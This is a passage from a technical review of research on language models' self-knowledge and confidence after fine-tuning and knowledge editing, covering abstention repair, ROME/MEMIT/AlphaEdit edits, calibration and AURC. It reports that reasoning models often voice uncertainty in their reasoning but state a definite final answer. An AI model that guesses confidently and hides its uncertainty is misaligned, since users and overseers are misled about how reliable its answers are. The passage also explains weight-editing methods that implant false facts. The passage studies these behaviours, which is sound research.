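Models trained to judge whether an answer is right also had a default rating for unfamiliar answers. They rated these answers as true if the unfamiliar answers in their training data were all true, and as false if those were all false. A trained confidence estimator could have the same weakness.

### Awareness and expression after fine-tuning

If guessing is a learned default, a model that has stopped abstaining might still be able to recognize the questions it should decline. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and found that it abstained substantially less often on FalseQA, whose questions contain false premises. When they trained the model further on examples of "I don't know", abstention rebounded sharply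 after only 60 gradient steps (updates to the weights). They took this as a sign that the model had kept its ability to recognize such questions.

Shi and colleagues also trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions. The probes had a high AUC in every layer of the fine-tuned model, whether they were trained on that model or trained on the original and applied without retraining. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves a model's awareness of its limits intact but damages its ability to express that awareness. Li and colleagues' survey calls these two abilities self-knowledge and self-expression.

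Their repair restores part of the original network. They take 128 examples of abstention and 128 of the fine-tuning task, and estimate how much each neuron matters to either one from the squared gradients of the loss. They then rank the neurons within each layer by

priority = s_honesty × log(s_honesty ÷ s_task)

where the two s values are the neuron's importance for abstention and for the task. Neurons that matter for abstention but little for the task rank highest. The researchers select the top half in each layer, keep only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed them most, and reset them to their earlier values. This affects 20% of the model's parameters. The restored neurons no longer fit well with the rest of the network, so a last step adds a correction that brings the activations on the abstention examples closer to the original model's.

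Shi and colleagues compared this repair with five others on five benchmarks of unanswerable questions, and reported two scores. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses to answer with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Repair | F1, mean of five benchmarks | Refusal gap, mean of five | F1 on SelfAware | Refusal gap on FalseQA | HotpotQA accuracy |
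|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 31.1 | 67.0% | 23.3 | 30.7% |
| Examples of abstention in the prompt | 25.6% | 14.3 | 40.2% | 7.1 | 30.7% |
| "I don't know" data mixed into fine-tuning | 63.7% | 5.7 | 48.5% | 2.3 | 29.2% |
| "I don't know" training afterward | 70.6% | 33.4 | 64.5% | 20.9 | 27.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 71.5% | 37.4 | 64.8% | 25.8 | 29.0% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 70.3% | 39.9 | 65.2% | 23.7 | 29.6% |
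| Restored neurons | 72.8% | 42.6 | 69.4% | 17.6 | 30.3% |

Restoring neurons gave the best averages and barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. It took about four minutes, less than half as long as the next-fastest method that retrained the model. On SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, all five other repair methods had a lower F1 than the unrepaired model. On FalseQA, restoring neurons raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.3% but narrowed the refusal gap.

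F1 can rise this way because it rewards indiscriminate refusal. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 67%. Mixing "I don't know" data into the fine-tuning produced almost exactly this score on FalseQA, with a gap of only 2 points. If half of FalseQA's questions are unanswerable, the two scores imply that the model refused about 50% of the questions with false premises and 26% of the ordinary ones before the repair, and about 89% and 71% with restored neurons. On this benchmark, the repair made the model refuse much more often but did not make it better at choosing which questions to refuse.

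The same calculation gives 86% and 65% for the model trained on "I don't know" data after fine-tuning. The recovery within 60 steps may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, which is easy to teach.

The choice of neurons may also matter less than the name of the method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, suggests. When Shi and colleagues chose the neurons at random but kept the correction step, the average F1 still rose from 52.0% to 65.4%, and selecting them carefully added another 7 points.

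### Questions that stay unanswerable

The probe results are less informative about updates, because the right classification of the test questions never changes. FalseQA questions are unanswerable because of their premises, so no fact that a model learns will make it possible to say how fast a winged leopard flies. The other benchmarks contain similar questions, such as ones about invented concepts and unsolved problems. A probe that separates these questions from ordinary ones should therefore work equally well before and after an update.

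A model's self-knowledge about ordinary facts has to change when fine-tuning adds or removes those facts. If a model learns who won an election, the question should become answerable, and if it later loses that fact, the question should become unanswerable again. A probe whose output stayed the same would miss both changes. Shi and colleagues show that a model can still recognize a false premise after fine-tuning, but they didn't test the probes on facts the model had gained or lost. Experiments that apply the same estimators to different checkpoints of a model test this more directly.

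Questions about recent events are a closer test, because whether a model can answer them depends on when its training data ended. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) included such questions in *AbstentionBench*, taking them from FreshQA, a regularly updated set. They compared the versions of October 28 and December 18, 2024, the second of which came after the training cutoff of every model they tested, and counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed. More accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining on this set, but better at it on math problems with missing information.

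One possible explanation is that a model with more knowledge of current affairs more often has an outdated answer to give. The comparison is only suggestive evidence about updates because it is between different models, not between versions of the same model.

Fine-tuning can also increase abstention. AbstentionBench reports results for successive training stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented series based on Llama 3.1 70B. The average share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 49% in the base model to 57% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference training, then fell slightly to 66% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Tülu's training data include examples from one of the benchmark's own sources that call for abstention, so the increase fits Kang and colleagues' account.

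Training for step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect. The table compares two reasoning models with the models they were made from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. This supports the distinction between awareness and expression without relying on probes. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers bias models toward definite ones. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, guessing can raise the score but not lower it, so reinforcement learning with these rewards would encourage the guessing that Schulman hoped it would prevent. These models are from 2024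 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Changing the answers in the training data

A developer might hope to prevent guessing by finding the training examples that cause it and removing them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They scored every fine-tuning example with an influence function, which estimates how a slightly larger weight on that example would change the trained model:

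influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and f is the average log-probability of an abstaining response to 300 unanswerable questions. L is the loss on training example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight in training will increase abstention.

In one example with a negative score, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the training answer was a long comparison. In one with a positive score, the request was for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer was that she is fictional.

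Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking and retrained the models. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers worked much better. The models abstained more often when the new answers were abstentions and less often when they were definite, and both changes were larger than when randomly chosen examples were rewritten. Deletion may do little because the model still learns to answer from thousands of other examples.

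The gains were largest for questions with false premises and questions with no known answer, the types used to compute the scores. Like the probe results, these gains don't show whether a model would change which questions it declines to answer after learning new facts.

*R-Tuning* does set its labels by what the model knows, but it sorts questions only into known and unknown. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces this with a graded score. Before fine-tuning Llama 3.2-3B, the researchers sampled five answers to each training question and calculated the share that were right. They then weighted each example's loss by

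weight = (5 × score + 1) ÷ 6

so a fact the model always got right had a weight of 1, and one it never got right had a weight of 1/6. For questions with a score of zero, they kept the correct answer in the training set and added a special marker meaning "I don't know" at the end. The trained model can then give its best answer and flag it as doubtful. The researchers compared the method with a version of R-Tuning that used the same marker, on general (HaluEval), medical (MedQA) and science (SciQ) questions.

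| Test set and method | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50.2% | 80.4% | 90% |
| HaluEval, weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | 92.1% | 56% |
| MedQA, R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90% |
| MedQA, weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | 91.2% | 51% |
| SciQ, R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44.4% | 47.6% | 74% |
| SciQ, weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | 78.3% | 22% |

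The weighted model flagged far fewer right answers, and its accuracy was on average only 1 point lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also missed many wrong answers. On SciQ, it flagged only about a fifth of them, as shown in the last column, which isn't in the paper but follows from the other three. Much of its advantage over R-Tuning comes from using the marker less often. R-Tuning's flags on MedQA were almost uninformative, since 83% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with about 80% of all its answers.

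The model used the marker less often on right answers when the prompt contained relevant information. When the researchers supplied a relevant passage with each HaluEval question, the share of right answers it flagged fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. The marker may not adjust as well to facts learned during fine-tuning, because the knowledge scores reflect what the model knew before training. A question with a score of zero appears in the training set with both its correct answer and the marker. If the model learns the answer from three passes through the data, it also learns to flag that answer as doubtful.

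The small weight on these examples limits the problem but also makes the method a poor way to add knowledge. The better the original model had known the answer to a new test question, the less often the fine-tuned model used the marker. The researchers didn't report how often it used the marker on the training questions it had learned to answer. A developer could resample the answers after training and correct the markers, but would have to repeat this after every update.

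## Editing facts in the weights and what it does to confidence

A knowledge-editing program takes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle is in Paris", and changes a few weight matrices so that the model completes the sentence with the new object. Both the facts the program changed and the far larger number it was supposed to leave alone matter for the model's self-knowledge afterward.

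### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute an edit

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, they added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 statements so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name. ROME changes one weight matrix W in such a layer. It treats W as a memory that takes in a key vector and returns a value vector, as in Kaplan and colleagues' account of lost facts.

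An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*. The program feeds the model short texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random opening, and averages the inputs that reach W at the last token of the name.
2. Find a value, v\*, that produces the new answer. With the weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the layer's output so that the model gives the new answer a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the subject as the same sort of thing.
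3. Write the pair into the matrix:

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, which the program estimates from Wikipedia. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. For another subject with key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k ÷ k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction on the right is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for unrelated ones. It plays the same role as the overlap between Bergadena and Milan, so a subject whose key is similar to the edited subject's receives part of the edit.

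ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds the internal state at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. It then works upward from the lowest layer, giving each one an equal share of the change still needed. Within a layer, the change to the weights is

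Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R holds the differences between the values those keys should produce and the values they produce now. C₀ represents what the layer already stores. It is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between ROME and MEMIT is that ROME inserts the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the least-squares compromise between new and old facts. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula moves a layer's output a fraction a ÷ (1 + a) of the way to its target, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. A larger λ reduces the value of a, which makes the edit less complete.

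AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaces this compromise with a restriction on the direction of the change. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and looks for directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then confines the edit to those directions, so that PK₀ ≈ 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The layer's outputs for the sampled facts therefore stay almost the same, however large Δ is. This protection is approximate, because a direction counts as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01, and it covers only knowledge that the sample represents. A further term protects facts introduced by earlier edits.

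### The three usual tests

Researchers usually check whether an edit works on the original prompt, whether it also works on paraphrases, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. In zsRE, a set of factual questions, the edited model passes the first two tests if the new answer is its most likely output. In CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built from 21,919 statements, most of them false, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. CounterFact's third test uses subjects for which the old answer is still correct, such as other landmarks in Seattle when the edit changes the location of one, and the old answer has to remain more probable than the new one.

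The ROME paper also gives the average margin between the two answers' probabilities. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Right answer ahead | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 100% | 97.9 points |
| Paraphrases | 96.4% | 62.7 points |
| Neighboring subjects | 75.4% (78.1% before the edit) | 4.2 points (5.0 before) |

On paraphrases, the edit nearly always passes, meaning the new answer is more probable than the old one, but the margin between them is a third smaller than on the edited prompt. Since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the new answer's average probability on paraphrases must be between 63% and 81%. The pass rate doesn't reflect the smaller margin because it records only which answer is more probable.

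The tests do reveal large failures. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J one by one, the model got 21.0% of the edited facts right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. When they made the same edits with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%.

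### Underconfidence about edited facts

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) measured whether the probability a model gives its edited answers matches how often they are correct. They used ROME, MEND and IKE to edit base and preference-trained versions of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MEND uses a small auxiliary network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, so it serves here as a comparison.

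The facts came from ZsRE and from a set of counterfactual statements based on Wikidata. One edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Hasegawa and colleagues tested each edit with its original prompt and with a reworded one. They measured confidence as the product of the answer's token probabilities.

On the original prompts, the models appear underconfident largely because their accuracy is too high to leave much room for overconfidence. Llama3-8B edited with ROME gave the new answer to 98.6% of the Wikidata prompts, and its signed error (mean confidence minus accuracy) was −0.045. Even complete certainty would have given a signed error of only +0.014. With IKE, several models reached 100% accuracy, where any confidence below 1 counts as underconfidence.

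The reworded prompts are a better test because accuracy on them is well below the maximum. The table shows the results for ROME on the Wikidata set, with mean confidence calculated from the two reported figures.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: mean confidence | Base: signed error | Preference-trained: accuracy | Preference-trained: mean confidence | Preference-trained: signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
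| Llama-2-7B | 0.529 | 0.425 | −0.104 | 0.403 | 0.433 | +0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.528 | −0.143 | 0.590 | 0.509 | −0.081 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.690 | 0.547 | −0.143 | 0.642 | 0.556 | −0.086 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.673 | 0.516 | −0.157 | 0.652 | 0.526 | −0.126 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.379 | 0.358 | −0.021 | 0.439 | 0.434 | −0.005 |

Four of the five base models were clearly underconfident, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole finding. The fifth, Mistral, was close to neutral. The finding also had exceptions on ZsRE, where ROME left Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B overconfident by 0.06 to 0.07 on the original prompts and nearly neutral on the reworded ones.

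Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that preference training pushes models toward overconfidence, so the two effects partly cancel. The table fits this, since the signed error is higher in the preference-trained version of all five pairs. But in four of the pairs, mean confidence after editing differs by 0.02 or less. Most of the apparent improvement comes from lower accuracy, because the edits carried over to fewer reworded prompts. Before editing, the preference-trained versions were more confident by 0.05 to 0.17, and in those four pairs the edit removed nearly all of the difference.

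The comparison with the unedited models is less informative because those models were usually wrong. Hasegawa and colleagues tested them on the old, true answers, and their accuracy on the reworded Wikidata prompts was at most 25%, with both versions of Qwen2.5-7B scoring 0%. A model that is never right can't be underconfident, so some of the shift toward underconfidence after an edit was unavoidable.

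The paper also doesn't specify which answer's probability counts as confidence when the model gives a wrong answer. If it were the probability of the correct answer, even a well-calibrated model would look underconfident, because every mistake would come with low confidence. Some results make this reading unlikely. Llama-2-7B-chat edited with MEND had a mean confidence of 0.35 on reworded Wikidata prompts but an accuracy of only 0.14, which is easier to explain if confidence is the probability of the model's own answer.

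That example also shows that a failed edit can produce overconfidence. The paper reports no AUC, so we don't know whether the model is less confident on the rewordings where an edit failed or about equally unsure of its right and wrong answers.

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the underconfidence arises because an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than any other, not raise its probability to match its accuracy. The optimization still favors higher probability, but editing methods limit how far it can go. The usual MEMIT settings listed in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allow at most 25 steps, penalize large changes, and cap the change at 0.75 of the length of the original internal state for GPT-J. ROME also computes v\* for only one wording of the question, which would explain why the probability drops when the question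 is paraphrased.

Underconfidence leads to needless checks of correct answers unless the developer refits the confidence threshold. It can also cause errors when the model samples its tokens at random, because the model will sometimes give another answer even though the edited one is the most likely. A long chain of reasoning offers many chances for this to happen.

### The right confidence for an edited fact

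All these calculations count the edited answer as correct. In most experiments, however, the edited answer is false, and the model was trained on a lot of text that contradicts it. A model that gives Syria a probability of 55% is underconfident if the edit counts as correct, but highly overconfident given the evidence.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that almost all evaluations test edits that replace true answers with false ones. Earlier work had found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's mistake, so results on false edits may not carry over to real updates. Hase and colleagues suggest testing with facts newer than the model's training data. This would also make it clearer whether underconfidence after an edit is a fault or reflects contrary evidence in the training data.

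The right confidence also depends on how strong the evidence for the new fact is, which an edit request doesn't specify. To make this precise, Hase and colleagues compared an edited model with a Bayesian one that counts how often each answer appears in the training text. If there are K possible answers, the Bayesian model gives an answer the probability

P(answer) = (1 + times seen) ÷ (K + all observations)

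Suppose there are ten possible answers and the training text contains the old one 20 times. If the edit counts as n observations of a new answer, the new answer's probability is (1 + n) ÷ (30 + n). This is 6% when n is 1, 95% when n is 550, and 97% when n is 1,000. Hase and colleagues ran their test with n set to 1,000 and with the smallest n that gives at least 95%.

They trained a model with 83 million parameters on an artificial world of 100,000 facts and edited it with a minimal form of LoRA (a small addition to the weights). Across all edits, the average gap between the model's probability for the edited sentence and the Bayesian probability fell from 0.23 to 0.05, so the model's confidence in the edited fact itself was about right.

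Editing a fact did not update the facts that should have followed from it. In this world, a person's school affects their likely occupation, so changing the school sometimes changes the best guess about the job. In those cases, the edited model answered the follow-up question correctly only 1% of the time, and the average gap in probability rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The model also failed to connect a fact with the statement that the fact is true. The mismatch between the two probabilities was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. If larger models behave the same way, self-grading measures such as P(True) could miss an edit that the answer's token probability reflects. However, this small model had not learned what "true" and "false" mean even before the edits, so the result may not generalize.

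Hase and colleagues also describe two conflicting ways a model can express confidence. A model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* can give the title a probability of 80%, or it can always write "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure of it", which gives the title a probability of 100%. Standard editors change only the probability of the answer, so raising it to 95% may leave the stated percentage unchanged. Nobody knows which way a given model mainly uses.

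An edited model sometimes has good reason to be unsure. In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe an edit that makes Lionel Messi a Dutch citizen. The edit doesn't settle where he was born, because he could have been born in the Netherlands or moved there later. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat either the bare fact or a description of an event that would explain it, such as an application for citizenship. Compared with the bare fact, the description made the model more certain of its answers to related questions in 79.6% of cases and less certain in 7.6%. They put the text in the prompt for this test, so the result doesn't show whether a description stored in the weights would have the same effect.

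### Methods that raise or set confidence

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, raise confidence in new facts that a developer supplies in the prompt. Their method, DeCK, runs the model with and without the new fact and scores each possible next token by

score = log P(token with the fact) − 0.2 × log P(token without it)

The first probability already includes a boost for words from the new fact, and DeCK discards tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability. The subtraction favors answers that the new fact has made more likely, which helps when the old answer is only slightly ahead. In one failed edit, the prompt raised the new answer, "English", from a raw score of 12.2 to 17.1, but the old answer, "French", was still at 17.6.

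DeCK raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14.3% to 45.7% on a difficult set of questions that require combining several facts. But it would strengthen a false fact as readily as a true one, and the gains are in accuracy, not calibration.

The confidence gained from an edit may also fade as more edits are made. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) used AlphaEdit to teach Llama 3.2 3B unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife serves as a screwdriver. A single edit moved most of the probability in a five-option question to the new answer. The new answer's probability gradually declined as they added up to 200 unrelated edits, though it generally remained the most likely option. A system that rejects answers below a confidence threshold could therefore start rejecting an edited answer many edits later, even though the answer hasn't changed.

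*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" to mean agreement with a group of people. Its method, SoftEdit, takes a question with several reasonable answers and makes the model give each one as often as people do. If 70% of people name one answer and 30% another, the model should give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This differs from self-knowledge, which concerns whether the model's own answer is right.

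SoftEdit learns a small change to the final layer for each question and applies it only when a new question closely resembles the edited one. On commonsense questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with people's answers from 0.04 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was 0.72 on reworded questions and 0.47 on similar questions where people's answers differed.

The experiment shows that an editing method can aim for a chosen probability instead of pushing one answer toward certainty. Repairing self-knowledge this way would require a target for each question, based on how likely the model is to answer it correctly. Qiu and colleagues take their targets from human votes, and they don't test whether the model's more confident answers are more often correct.

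### Facts that nobody edited

The usual tests check whether a model's answers about unrelated facts stay the same after an edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that scores on neighboring subjects fell steadily as ROME and MEMIT made more edits in sequence. Fang and colleagues found that 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B lowered the score on neighboring facts from 89% to 52% with MEMIT and to 68% with AlphaEdit.

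An update can also change how much a model relies on its memory. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested this for facts that were not edited. Many deployed models receive documents from a search system and have to rely on either the document or their memory when the two conflict. Anand made 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using statements from CounterFact, then tested the model on 174 facts about other subjects. The original model had recalled each of these facts confidently and correctly with three different prompts.

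For each fact, Anand wrote one passage that agreed with the model's memory and three that named the same alternative answer. The first of these presented it as a genuine update, the second as a plain but false claim, and the third as a claim backed by unsupported authority. The measure compares the two answers' probabilities:

M = log P(alternative answer | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage)

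A positive M means the model favors the alternative, and a large value in either direction means it chooses confidently. The model should accept the genuine update and reject the other two claims.

This measures how much a model trusts its memory relative to a document. The model doesn't report how sure it is or whether it knows the answer. It could do badly because it can no longer tell how well it knows a fact, or because it misjudges how a passage presents its claim.

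To see whether confident choices were more often right, Anand used the risk-coverage curve. One ranks the decisions from most to least confident and supposes that the system acts only on the first few. Coverage is the share of decisions it acts on, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. With four decisions, two of them right, the order makes a large difference:

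| Decisions, most confident first | Risk after one, two, three and four decisions | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Wrong, right, wrong, right | 1, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 | 0.67 |

Both sequences have an accuracy of 50%. In the first, a system could act on only its two most confident decisions and make no mistakes. In the second, its most confident decision is wrong. Like AUC, AURC depends on the ranking, so multiplying every margin by the same positive constant leaves it unchanged. Adjusting a single temperature corrected much of the miscalibration that Kadavath and colleagues saw after preference training, but it can't repair a damaged ranking. Unlike AUC, AURC also rises when the overall error rate does.

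### What 1,000 edits did to the ranking

Anand edited the model with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and LoRA at a gentle and an aggressive setting. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Spread is the standard deviation of the margin M across facts, relative to the unedited model, measured on passages with plain false claims.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | ECE | Spread | Rise in AURC |
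|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0.296 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.313 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.299 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.311 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.266 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.273 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

After the gentle LoRA edits, the model's score on MMLU, the set of four-option exam questions, was unchanged, but its AURC rose by 0.107. The ECE that Anand reports alongside each MMLU score barely changed, and it improved with aggressive LoRA. A developer who checked only accuracy and ordinary calibration would have missed the rise in AURC.

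Editing did the most damage to the model's most confident decisions, which are the ones a cautious system would act on. Anand reports that the error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 0.217 to 0.342, while the overall error rate rose about a third as much. Anand does not name the editing method.

Gentle LoRA shifted the median choice strongly toward memory and MEMIT shifted it slightly toward the document, but AURC rose by about the same amount with both. The margins for different facts also became more alike in both cases, so the change was more than a general shift toward memory or the document.

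The identical MMLU scores don't rule out a small loss of ability. All the reported scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of 400 questions. If so, a score of 0.6275 means 251 right answers both times, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Perplexity also tripled, which Anand acknowledges as damage.

### Controls and remaining explanations

Anand's main controls test whether any comparable damage would have the same effect. Random changes of matched size in the same layers raised AURC by only 0.005. Anand then made the random changes larger in five steps. At the largest size, MMLU fell to 0.3725 and perplexity rose to 26, close to the figure for gentle LoRA, but AURC rose by 0.088, less than with either MEMIT or gentle LoRA. General damage can therefore disturb the ranking, but the edits disturbed it more relative to how much ability the model lost.

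Another control kept the editing procedure but shuffled the answers, so that each edit trained the model toward another fact's answer. After 100 edits, aggressive LoRA roughly halved the spread whether the answers were matched or shuffled. Anand therefore treats that result as a side effect of fine-tuning. Anand reports no such control for gentle LoRA, so its result may also come from fine-tuning in general and have little to do with the edited facts. With MEMIT, 1,000 shuffled edits destroyed the model, so that comparison was useless.

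MEMIT writes to five layers in this model, and Anand tested the change to each one. Applying the change to any one layer alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03. Leaving any one layer's change out of the full edit raised the spread from 0.62 to between 0.79 and 0.85. The drop in spread depends on the combination of changes, so testing each layer alone would not have found it.

The model firmly knew all 174 facts before editing, but Anand doesn't report how many each edited model could still recall without a document. If the edits weakened the memories, relying more on documents could be reasonable, and some of the rise in AURC would reflect lost knowledge. If the memories survived, the edits would have damaged how the model weighs them. Asking the edited models the same 174 questions without a document would help distinguish these two explanations.

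The direction of the result is fairly robust, since AURC also rose with paraphrased questions, with facts from ZsRE, and in Mistral-7B. The size of the rise is less certain. In Mistral, it ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the same 1,000 gentle LoRA edits, and the ZsRE test had only 66 facts.

### Retrieval and the collapsed editors

Anand also tested the edited models in a working retrieval system, where they wrote free-form answers. The collection contained a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, along with 600 irrelevant ones. A fixed search program retrieved the same three documents for every model, and these were always the three competing ones. Accuracy was 0.592 before editing, 0.471 after gentle LoRA and 0.454 after MEMIT. This is a stress test, because ordinary searches would produce fewer conflicts.

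Across five checkpoints from two editors, the models whose AURC rose more were also less accurate in this test. The margin was less useful for predicting which individual answers would be wrong. After gentle LoRA, it predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.523 for the model's confidence before editing. After MEMIT, the margin was nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.513, while the model's confidence before editing reached 0.603. A developer could use the measure to compare versions of a model, but not to decide reliably which answers to withhold.

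AlphaEdit's accuracy in the retrieval test was 0.029 because the edits had broken the model. Its MMLU score of 0.2750 is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so its rise in AURC doesn't specifically measure trust in memory. On Mistral, MEMIT and aggressive LoRA also fell to chance, at 0.2425 and 0.2125. Three of Anand's five main combinations of model and method collapsed after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 1.00 and the test of neighboring facts showed nothing unusual. A model can pass a test that checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if it can't do anything else.

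Anand's AlphaEdit result contrasts with that of Fang and colleagues, who found that Llama 3 8B still passed 98.9% of the tests of edit success and 94.2% of those on paraphrases after 2,000 edits. Differences in the models or settings may explain the contrast. Anand estimated the statistics on existing knowledge from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which could matter because AlphaEdit uses these statistics to decide which directions are safe to change. AlphaEdit's MMLU score also varied with the order and grouping of the edits. It was 0.2450 and 0.5175 in two other orders, and 0.5750 when Anand applied the edits in batches of 200.

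## What a model says about facts that were replaced or implanted

Most of the experiments so far asked a model to produce an answer. Users also ask models to confirm answers, and many automated systems have a model check its own draft. After an update, the answer a model produces can contradict the one it confirms. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured both kinds of response while they taught models new facts, trained them on unrelated material, and replaced the facts with different ones.

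### Producing an answer and recognizing it

"What is the capital of France?" asks a model to produce an answer, and "Is Paris the capital of France?" asks it to recognize one. Davidson and colleagues score production as the share of questions answered correctly, and recognition as

recognition = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

A model that accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses at random.

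The researchers used 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences and contained no questions. They fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. In every recognition test, they asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to say "true" wouldn't raise the score.

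Every model learned to recognize a fact before it could produce it. For part of the training, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali cures the disease but couldn't name the drug when asked for a cure. More training usually closed this gap, although the smaller Phi-4 still had one at the end. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so a developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the gap has opened or closed.

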